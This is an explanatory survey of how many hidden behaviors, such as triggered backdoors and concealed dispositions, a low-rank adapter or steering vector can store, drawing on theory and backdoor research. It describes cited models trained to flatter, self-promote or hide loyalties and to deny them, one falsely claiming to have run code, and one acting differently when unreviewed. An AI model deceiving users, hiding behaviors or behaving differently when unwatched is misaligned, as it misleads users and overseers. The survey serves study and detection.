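# How many hidden behaviors a low-rank adapter or steering vector can carry

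## Adapters, steering vectors and hidden behaviors

A low-rank adapter is a small file that changes how a large language model behaves. Users load it with the model to make the model write in a certain style, sort emails or answer medical questions, for example. A steering vector also changes the model's behavior, but it is an even smaller file, containing one list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while the model runs. Both leave the original model, called the base model, unchanged, so one copy can serve many purposes.

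Such a file can also carry a hidden behavior, one that the model has acquired, that nobody has told the user about, and that ordinary use does not reveal. How many hidden behaviors one file can hold depends on its size and form, the base model, and what counts as one behavior.

### Weights, activations and the weight delta

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. These matrices form layers, which the model applies one after another. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token becomes a vector of fixed length. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. The layer does this in two parts, using attention to bring in information from other tokens and a feedforward network, or MLP, to process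 each token separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and the values that pass between layers activations.

An adapter changes a model's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, while a steering vector changes its activations, which the model recomputes for each input.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of a particular task. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight delta, ΔW. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a matrix's delta as exactly what the fine-tune did to it. Most of the delta relates to the ordinary task, and any changes that implement a hidden behavior are mixed in with the rest.

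### The low-rank adapter

A delta for the whole model is as big as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way round this. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple, in the sense that a few directions in each matrix are enough to express it. So they froze the original weights and trained only two thin matrices beside each one. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation.) For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, the adapted matrix is

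W′ = W + (a/r)BA

Here B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, and a is a fixed scale. A common choice is a = r, which makes the factor 1.

For an activation vector x entering the layer, A computes r weighted sums of the entries of x. B multiplies each sum by its own fixed direction, and the layer adds the results to its normal output Wx. At rank 1 there is one sum and one direction, so the output barely changes for inputs whose sum is near zero and changes a lot for inputs whose sum is large. A very small change to a matrix can therefore leave the output for most inputs almost unchanged and still alter it for a few.

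Training updates only A and B, so the adapter has r(d_in + d_out) parameters per matrix, compared with d_in × d_out for the full delta. The table shows these counts for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size, and for a steering vector of the same width. File sizes assume two bytes per number.

| What the file stores | Numbers | Share of the full delta | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight delta | 16,777,216 | 100% | 33.6 MB |
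| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 262 KB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 16 KB |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% | 8 KB |

Whole adapters are bigger than these rows suggest because they usually cover many matrices. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix and cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes an adapter for a model of 350 million parameters with a weights file of 6.3 MB. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), even the rank-1 adapters for two small Qwen2.5 models had 550,000 and 1.15 million parameters, since they covered every linear layer. Rank limits the directions available in each matrix, but a model has many matrices, so a rank-1 adapter can have room for more than one behavior.

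### The steering vector

A steering vector leaves every matrix alone. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h by

h′ = h + cv

where v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h, and c sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built such vectors without any training. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. A vector made from the word "weddings" in this way got GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to bring up weddings in more than 90% of its completions at the best layer. Without the vector the figure was about 2%.

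Turner and colleagues liken these vectors to "virtual bias terms", and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make the comparison exact. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where the bias b is a vector of constants, so adding a steering vector v, scaled by c, to the output is the same as adding cv to b. LoRA changes W, so the term it adds, BAh, varies with the incoming activation h, whereas a steering vector adds the same term for every input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction.

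In a LoRA adapter, the matrix A can learn to respond to a particular input, such as one that triggers a hidden behavior. A fixed steering vector has no such component, so its effect can depend on the input only through later layers or through software that controls when the vector is added.

Adapters and steering vectors also differ widely in file size. In a model with 32 layers and four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices per layer, a rank-16 adapter on all 128 matrices holds 16.8 million numbers (about 34 MB), while one steering vector holds 4,096 (8 KB). In practice the difference seems to be smaller, often about tenfold according to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, presumably because many steering methods intervene at more than one point.

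### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

In Khilar's harmless test case, a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima. But if the question opens with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the guess, right or wrong.

This is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger here is the code phrase. The payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present, is agreeing with the user's wrong guess.

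Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 questions, and for a working backdoor it was close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the advertised task when no trigger is present. It has to stay roughly unchanged, or the owner would notice a problem, and in the quiz models it stayed at about 0.88.

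Khilar's models were full fine-tunes, but the same pattern appears in adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to classify prompts as malicious or benign, with a trigger that makes malicious prompts pass as benign. In one comparison, the backdoored adapter had an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy was 0.957, the same as the clean adapter's, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

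An attack success rate means little without a baseline. Lelle's clean adapter let through 1.7% of the malicious prompts that carried the trigger phrase, so a 100% success rate is a real effect. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the model misclassified about 20% of inputs containing phrases with no special role, so a 20% success rate there would not be evidence of a backdoor. Scoring rules also differ. Lelle's protocol counts an unreadable answer to a triggered malicious prompt as a success for the attacker, because a filter that returns nonsense hasn't flagged anything.

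A trigger can be broader than a fixed phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey triggers that are long templates, topics or cues in another language, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditions. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a model that warns users about obvious dangers except when its instructions indicate, in any of several wordings, that nobody will review the answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, states in its glossary that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

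Some hidden behaviors have no trigger, and some were not planted by anyone. Kane and colleagues also studied an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this behavior, and it took a large automated search to find prompts that bring it out. So a strange behavior that appears after someone loads an adapter may already have been in the base model. To check whether the adapter is responsible, one has to try the same input without it.

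### Four meanings of "how many"

If the quiz model agreed with wrong guesses after any of ten code phrases, we could count that as ten backdoors or as one. The literature uses both kinds of count, as well as two others, and none can be converted into another.

One can count triggers that share a payload. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning* tests three phrases, including "James Bond" and "Paris France", that all cause the same kind of misclassification. Each worked about as well alongside the others as it did alone. Extra triggers of this kind plausibly need little extra capacity, since the model has to learn the payload only once and each new phrase only has to activate it. Many more triggers can also work than were planted. Lelle trained an adapter on a single citation of an internet standard (an "RFC"), and the payload then appeared for RFC citations in general, 96% of the time on average. The count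 therefore depends partly on whether one treats these citations as one trigger or as thousands.

A model has to do more when each trigger has its own payload, because it must keep the pairs apart as well as store them. The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) have eight such pairs. Each trigger is a sequence of three random words, and the payloads are innocuous: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, giving its name as Bob or Alice, and writing in upper or lower case. If the French trigger sometimes produced German, that would be interference, in which one stored behavior disturbs another that uses the same parameters or directions. A success rate averaged over all the triggers could hide much of this interference.

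Other hidden behaviors are broad dispositions that need no code phrase. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used rank-64 LoRA adapters to give models one of 14 such behaviors, then trained the models not to admit to it when asked. Some of these behaviors, like flattery and self-promotion, affect a large share of all answers, while others, like a secret loyalty to some country, appear only when the subject comes up. Without a trigger there is no attack success rate to report, so Sheshadri and colleagues wrote openings for 50 scenarios per behavior, had another model grade the responses, and compared the results with the untrained model's.

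Each of the 56 models in *AuditBench* carries one of 14 behaviors, so the benchmark shows that an adapter can hold one such disposition, but not how many it could hold together. Unlike several backdoors, several dispositions can all be active in the same answer. If a model flatters, promotes itself and invents citations, these behaviors may become too noticeable to stay hidden before the adapter runs out of parameters to store them.

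Finally, one can measure capacity in bits of stored information instead of behaviors, as Tan and colleagues do for adapters. Bits provide a common unit, but converting them into a number of behaviors requires knowing how many bits a behavior takes.

The quiz model with ten phrases has ten triggers, one payload and no broad disposition, while a model that flatters everybody has one disposition and no trigger. Any claim about how many behaviors fit in a file is hard to interpret unless it is clear which of these the researchers measured.

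### What the downloader knows

Li and colleagues treat the distribution of adapters as a route of attack in its own right. The attacker only has to publish an adapter that people want to use, and does not need access to anyone else's training run or computers.

According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, an adapter in the company's format consists of a weights file, which contains A and B for each adapted matrix, and a configuration file, which can record the rank, the scale, the kinds of matrix adapted and the name of the base model. It usually comes with a model card, a description for human readers that the software does not need. The user has to obtain the base model separately. The configuration has no entry for the training examples.

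Lelle sets out what an adapter's user and its producer each know and can do. The user has the adapter's weights, the base model and a statement of the adapter's purpose, and can run any test inputs on it. Some users also have a trusted adapter for the same task to compare it with. Users do not have the training data, do not know the trigger or the payload if there is one, and cannot verify who made the file or how. The producer chose the data, controlled the training and could test the result before publishing it. The producer cannot alter the base model, which users can check against a public fingerprint, and cannot change the software around it or insert text into a particular user's prompts. Someone therefore has to supply the trigger later, and if the adapter is used in a filter that screens messages from the public, anyone who knows the phrase can do that.

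A user who can run tests still has a lot to search. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length. The actual search is easier, because related phrases may set off the same backdoor, as they did for Lelle, but the user does not know which family of phrases to try. A user who does not know the payload might also find the trigger and notice nothing odd. For example, a quiz model that agrees with a guess looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the guess is wrong.

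Researchers who plant backdoors know every one they planted and can test each of them, so their experiments can show how many behaviors a file held. A user who tests a stranger's adapter and finds two behaviors learns only that it has at least two.

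## What theory says a low-rank update or a single vector can express

### Counting bits and free dimensions

A file cannot store more information than it has bits. A rank-16 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 131,072 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits each. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits at the same precision.

To turn these figures into a number of backdoors, suppose that each trigger is an arbitrary sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, as in Khilar's quiz model, and that each payload is one of eight things the base model can already do. Specifying one such pair takes about 62 bits for the trigger and 3 for the payload. The adapter then has room for roughly 32,000 arbitrary pairs and the steering vector for roughly 1,000. (The order of the pairs doesn't matter, so the true ceilings are somewhat higher.)

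These ceilings apply when someone other than the producer picks the triggers. A producer who can choose convenient triggers, or who accepts related phrases as triggers too, could fit more. For example, Lelle's adapter was trained on one RFC citation but responded to RFC citations in general. However, training never uses a file's full capacity, and Tan and colleagues measured how many bits per parameter it does store.

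The 131,072 numbers are also not quite independent. For any invertible r by r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged, so many different files describe the same weight delta. M has r² entries, and subtracting them leaves

2dr − r² = r(2d − r)

free dimensions for a d by d matrix. With d = 4,096 and r = 16 that is 130,816, only 256 fewer than the number of parameters.

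*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) uses the same count to derive a limit on what an adapter can memorize. A rank-r update of a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) free dimensions. Each training example imposes at least one constraint on the update, so when examples outnumber free dimensions, there are some label assignments that no rank-r update can fit. The theorem doesn't show which assignments these are, or that an adapter can memorize every smaller dataset. Steele treats it as a qualitative guide for classification, where the right label only has to score higher than the others.

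Steele's experiment is consistent with this. Steele trained adapters for a small language model to sort news articles by topic, with up to 60% of the labels randomly scrambled. With clean labels, every rank from 2 to 64 exceeded 99% accuracy on the training data. With many labels scrambled, ranks 2 and 4 fell short, while ranks 32 and 64 could come close to 100% even when 40% were scrambled. Random labels are the hardest case because there is no pattern to learn. A backdoor is much more regular because it always pairs the same trigger with the same payload, so it should need far less capacity than the same number of scrambled examples.

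### Why rank is not the number of behaviors

An adapter's rank limits only how many numbers A computes from the activation in each adapted matrix. A single number can take many values, and later layers can respond differently to each of them, so a rank of 16 does not imply a limit of 16 behaviors.

Take rank 1, where A computes one number, s. Suppose that s is 0 on ordinary text and 1, 2 or 3 when one of three triggers is present. The adapter adds s times a fixed direction to the layer's output. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Three ReLU neurons in a later layer can be combined into a detector for trigger k:

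p_k = ReLU(s − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − k) + ReLU(s − k − 1)

This equals 1 when s = k and 0 at every other whole number.

| Input | s | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trigger 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each detector can drive a different payload, so one direction is enough for three backdoors, and in principle for many more. In practice, s would vary with the surrounding text, so the values for different triggers would have to differ by more than that variation. The later layers also belong to the base model, so they must already contain neurons with suitable thresholds, or the adapter must create them by changing later matrices as well.

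A matrix can hold more associations than its rank even without such layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a matrix that works as a lookup table. The matrix turns an input's vector into another vector, and the answer is the output in a fixed list that best matches the result. The paper proves that a d by d matrix of rank m can store N input-output pairs if m × d exceeds N times some power of log N. The construction multiplies each output vector by its input vector to form a rank-1 matrix, sums these matrices, and projects the sum onto m random directions. For d = 4,096 and m = 16, m × d is 65,536, although the logarithms could reduce the number of pairs considerably.

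This rule describes how storage scales, but it fails at rank 1. There the result always lies along a single line, so only two outputs can be the best match, one for each direction along the line. The three-trigger example avoids this limit because it has ReLU neurons after the matrix.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) worked out the constants for the same kind of memory in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. If p is the largest number of pairs the memory can store, p log p / d² approaches 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank as d grows. For d = 4,096, this gives about 630,000 pairs at full rank and 400,000 at quarter rank, though the formula is only approximate at finite sizes. A low-rank matrix therefore stores associations fairly efficiently, since at quarter rank it has 44% of the full-rank matrix's free dimensions but reaches 62% of its limit.

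Parallel work in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) completes the proof for full rank. At lower ranks, Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a matrix can reach these limits, but only a conjecture and simulations support the claim that it can't exceed them. A quarter of full rank here is 1,024, far above the rank of most adapters.

Both sets of results assume random input and output vectors, with a different output for each input. They also cover only how the memory responds to inputs it has stored. A backdoored adapter must also leave the model's behavior on ordinary text nearly unchanged, so these figures probably overstate how much it could hold.

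### Nearly orthogonal directions and interference

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other, but far more if small overlaps are acceptable. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 1/64, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A standard probability argument shows that one can choose about e^(dε²/4) directions with no two having a cosine above ε. For d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions when ε is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when ε is 0.2.

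Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress and recover their inputs. Given five features, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important when features were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were rare.

When k overlapping directions are active at once, measuring one also picks up a little of the others. This interference partly cancels if the overlaps have random signs, leaving an error of about √(k/d) of the signal, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 5% with 10 active directions and 31% with 400. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to k.

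Nonlinear layers help recover features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that a ReLU can suppress small interference. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as k² to recover every combination of k active features, while suitable nonlinear methods need a width that grows as k, up to a logarithmic factor.

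*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that rare features are easier to pack together because interference arises when several are active at the same time. Backdoors are very rarely active. An ordinary input contains no trigger and a triggered one usually contains only one, so k, the number of features active at once, is 1 for most purposes. Broad dispositions can be active together in one answer, so they should start to interfere when there are far fewer of them.

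Stored backdoors can interfere with each other even when only one trigger is present. In a linear memory with N stored pairs, the active trigger's vector overlaps slightly with every other trigger's vector, and each overlap adds a little of the wrong payload as noise. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates the ratio of noise to signal at about N/d, so accurate recall breaks down once N is well above d. Nichani and colleagues could get close to d² pairs because they required only that the right output score higher than every other output. The noise is spread over d dimensions, so little of it points towards any particular wrong output. The number of backdoors that fit therefore depends on how accurately the later layers need the payload's vector to be recalled.

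In an adapter, a trigger must also pass through the matrix A, which reduces it to r numbers. Random directions in 16 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.25, so a single rank-16 update can fit few nearly orthogonal triggers. An adapter would have to use several matrices or rely on later layers to separate the triggers if it were to hold many of them.

### The rank needed to copy another network

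Instead of counting stored pairs, one can ask what rank would let an adapter turn one network into another. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, started with purely linear networks. The base model multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and the target is a single matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the base matrices. If every layer gets a rank-R update, the adapted product can match the target exactly once

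R ≥ rank(E) / L

The proof splits the change in the product into L terms, one for each layer. Each term has rank at most R, so their sum can have rank up to RL. Zeng and Lee then choose the updates so that the terms add up to E. When R is too small for this, the best possible error is the largest part of E left after removing its RL strongest directions. Because ranks add up across layers, depth is one reason a model can do a lot with a low-rank adapter.

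Zeng and Lee extended this to fully connected ReLU networks by letting the adapter change the biases as well as the weights. With large enough biases, every ReLU in a group of layers receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged, so the group becomes linear. Each group then copies one layer of the target. The sufficient rank is the width of the network times the target's depth, divided by the base model's depth. With a rank-256 adapter, a 32-layer network of width 4,096 could copy any two-layer network of the same width. In tests on networks of width 16, the error fell to nearly zero at the predicted rank of 8. At lower ranks, ordinary training often did better than the construction from the proof.

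A rank of half the embedding size is enough for an adapter to make one transformer copy another of the same size. In a model of width 4,096, that rank is 2,048, which is much higher than the ranks people use. But the theorem allows any target network, and copying one is far harder than adding a few behaviors, since a backdoored model is the base model with some changes. Zeng and Lee's bounds get smaller as the two networks get closer.

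The transformers in Zeng and Lee's proof have no skip connections, the paths that add each layer's result back to the residual stream, and real language models depend on them. The proof also shows only that a suitable adapter exists. As *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out, Zeng and Lee did not analyze any fine-tuning algorithm, so training might not find that adapter.

### The rank needed to fit N examples

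In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) studied training on N examples for a model with K output numbers, where K is the number of classes in a classification task. They assumed that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs vary linearly with the change. Earlier experiments had found this assumption to hold for many language tasks, though not all.

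Jang and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning has a best solution, it has one whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. For a fixed K, this limit on r grows as the square root of N. The training data constrain the update through only KN numbers. The proof embeds the update in a larger symmetric matrix of the same rank r, which can vary in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways. If that is more than KN, the matrix can be changed without affecting any training output until its rank drops. Repeating this step eventually gives a solution that satisfies the inequality.

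Their other main theorem covers adapters with r(r + 1)/2 > KN. After a tiny random change to the training objective, nearly every such problem has no spurious local minima, which are points where training can get stuck even though a better solution exists. Their experiment used N = 32 examples and K = 2 classes, so KN = 64. r(r + 1)/2 is 55 at rank 10 and 66 at rank 11, so the guarantee starts at rank 11. Training on six language tasks reached the same final loss with and without LoRA, but lower ranks took longer.

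The guarantee is weaker for a model that writes text. Its outputs are scores for every token in the vocabulary, so K could be 49,152. The guarantee would then require a rank of about 1,770 even for 32 examples of one token each. People routinely train adapters on far more data at far lower ranks, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary. N also counts training examples rather than behaviors, and one backdoor may take hundreds of examples or just a few. Neither this theorem nor Zeng and Lee's sets an upper limit on the number of behaviors a low-rank adapter can hold.

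### Low rank and resistance to poisoning

Low rank might still make hidden behaviors harder to plant. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on training data that an attacker had partly corrupted. They concluded that LoRA is more resistant to backdoors but less resistant to untargeted poisoning, which is meant only to lower accuracy.

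Liang and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two examples would change the weights during training. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so they can compare LoRA with full fine-tuning without simulating the training. For a single layer, LoRA's kernel equals that of full fine-tuning plus a term that depends on AᵀA − I, where I is the identity matrix. They show that this term cannot be positive if the random starting values in A have a variance below 1/n for a layer with n inputs, a condition that standard software meets by using 1/(3n). They derive from this that LoRA's training has a simpler geometry, in which corrupted examples move the weights less. They argue that the same simplicity leaves LoRA less able to cope with large amounts of bad data. The size of the effect depends on the rank and the starting variance,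 and the effect disappears at full rank with a variance of 1/n.

The derivation also assumes the two methods differ in only one layer, so the experiments matter more than they would for an exact theorem. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on language tasks such as judging sentiment and spotting duplicate questions. They corrupted 5% to 35% of the data for untargeted poisoning and 0.1% to 0.45% for backdoors. The results supported both parts of their conclusion.

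Steele's account seems to conflict with this finding, because it argues that low rank helps an adapter ignore scrambled labels, a simple form of untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues have the more direct evidence, since Steele left a thorough comparison with full fine-tuning to future work. But the two findings may be compatible, because an adapter can fail to memorize bad labels and still lose accuracy from them.

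Resisting the planting of a backdoor is also different from removing one. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) examined federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, and found that a well-planted backdoor lasted longer after the attack when the LoRA rank was lower. Fine-tuning with LoRA often fails to remove a backdoor, and in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), Luong and Chen blame this less on low rank than on updates that are too weak and point in unhelpful directions.

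Liang and colleagues' attacker can only add bad examples to training that someone else runs, whereas the producer of a malicious adapter controls the whole process. That control makes a large difference. For image generators, *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of about 5% for adapters trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way, and up to 99.8% with a purpose-built method. So the extra resistance is weak evidence of how many backdoors a determined producer could fit in a file.

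### How a constant vector can have different effects

A steering vector is the same for every input, but its effect can vary because the layers after it are nonlinear. For example, a later ReLU neuron might receive an input of −0.5 for one prompt and −3 for another, and so output zero for both. A steering vector that raises the neuron's input by 1 changes these values to 0.5 and −2, so the neuron now outputs 0.5 for the first prompt but still outputs zero for the second.

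If the neuron's input is higher when a particular phrase is present, the vector has in effect lowered the threshold for detecting that phrase. A fixed vector could act as a backdoor in this way. The base model has to distinguish the trigger from other text, and the vector only has to make that difference affect the output. But the vector also affects thousands of other neurons on every input, and all those side effects have to stay small enough for the model to look normal in ordinary use.

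*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams and Ryoo, 2024) shows that a network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its biases are trained. Being limited to adding constants is therefore not a barrier in itself. However, the network may need to be very wide, and all its biases are free, whereas a steering vector offers only d free numbers at one point in a network of fixed size. The theorem does not show how much one such vector can do.

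Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested how much of an adapter's improvement constant vectors can reproduce in real language models. They split what each trained rank-8 adapter adds into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the average alone preserved 85% of the improvement from the adapter. They then trained a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector per layer. It reached a mean accuracy of 0.746 on these tasks, compared with 0.745 for the rank-8 adapters and 0.620 for the base models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million.

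Most of those tasks draw on abilities that the base model already has, and so do many payloads, such as answering in French or agreeing with the user. But the base model can't have learned an arbitrary link between a trigger and a payload. The closest cases in the study are a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules the model could learn only from the adaptation data. On these tasks, the average part of a LoRA adapter preserved less of the improvement (74%), but a shift adapter trained on them from the start did as well as LoRA. Constant vectors can therefore store arbitrary associations if the base model can look them up. However, Gröger and colleagues used a vector at every layer, and a single steering vector has only one layer's share of those parameters.

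## Measured storage in bits

The size of a file limits how many backdoors it can hold, but training does not get close to that limit. Researchers measure how much training stores by giving a model data with no pattern, which it can only memorize, and counting the bits it retains. Tan and colleagues did this for LoRA adapters in July 2026 and found 2 to 3.4 bits for each number in the adapter. Each number usually takes up 16 bits in the file.

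### Counting memorized bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a compression program can use those probabilities to encode a text. If the model gives the whole text x a probability of p(x), the encoded length in bits is

ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. If a text takes fewer bits to encode after training, the model has gained information that helps predict it. With ordinary text, some of that gain comes from learning the language better in general, which is hard to separate from memorizing the particular text.

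Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided the problem by training models on random tokens. One random sequence gives no clue to another, so any saving has to come from memory. Tan and colleagues followed the same approach. Their sequences have 64 tokens, each drawn at random from the same 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. The memorized bits of a sequence are

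m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

For example, if the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode instead of 704, so the model has memorized 640 bits. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data and found less than 0.25 memorized bits per sequence.

An adapter starts at a disadvantage in this test because its base model was trained to predict ordinary language. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, needs an average of 1,068 bits to encode one of these sequences, 364 more than random guessing would need. The adapter's measured storage rises above zero only after it has removed that excess.

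### How much an adapter stores

Most of the tests used a base model with only 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train for a long time. Tan and colleagues trained each kind of adapter on larger and larger sets of sequences until the number of bits it stored stopped growing, and took the highest number as its capacity. A rank-16 adapter stored about 620,000 bits from either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 from 8,192. The last set contained 5.8 million bits, so the adapter was close to full.

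The readings also depend on training time. They were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. They still rose by 2% to 7% between 128,000 and 256,000 steps, so the final figures are slightly too low.

| What Tan and colleagues trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
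| LoRA, MLP only, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA, attention only, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| Prompt tuning, 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

Increasing the rank from 1 to 16 multiplies the number of parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23, so storage grows slightly faster than parameter count, at least in this range.

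The three adapters with about 37,000 parameters differ mainly in which matrices they change. The one on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much per parameter as the one on the attention layers. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter changes the activations at the current token directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the gap was wider, at 2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53, but the attention adapter was also sensitive to the training settings and stored nothing at a higher learning rate. An estimate of how much a stranger's adapter could hold should therefore consider which matrices it changes as well as its size. The configuration file can list those matrices.

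Tan and colleagues had to stop training earlier for larger models. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it stored 2.00 after 16,000 steps, and the figure was still rising. Three older Pythia models gave only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter, and two of them started with a much larger excess to remove.

The base model's knowledge seems to matter little for storing random data. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on an untrained base model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the same model after training on Wikipedia text. But the untrained model's output scores covered such a narrow range that it could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplies all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter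 on the untrained model and 2.96 on the trained one.

*Memorization for Good* (2023), an earlier study of using language models for encryption, suggested the opposite. It reports that GPT-2 could memorize random data with only 1,000 free parameters if it was pretrained, but not efficiently if its weights were random. The narrow range of output scores might also explain that result, though nobody has checked.

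### How full models compare

Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch, most of them for a million steps. These models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and total storage grew in proportion to model size. Tan and colleagues' figure for training a whole model, 3.95 bits per parameter, is close to this, which suggests that their method works.

Numerical precision had little effect on storage capacity. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the file size added only 9% to what the model could store. An adapter saved at higher precision therefore probably doesn't have room for many more hidden behaviors.

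Other experiments have given lower figures than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 in a similar test with random labels and a different family of transformers. Earlier work that counted facts instead of random tokens found about 2. All these figures are lower limits on what the parameters could hold, because each experiment measured what a particular kind of training achieved.

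### Secrets planted in ordinary training data

Tan and colleagues also tested whether an adapter would store secrets while it learned a normal task, since an adapter that has learned only random tokens has little practical use. They used a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Most of the training examples showed the model an invented personnel record and asked for one of its fields, so the model could read the answer in the prompt. A few asked for something that was not in the prompt, such as "What is the code of user80400?", which the model could answer only from memory.

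This setup resembles a backdoor, with the question as the trigger and the secret answer as the payload. Accuracy on the normal task was 100% whether or not the adapter had stored the secrets.

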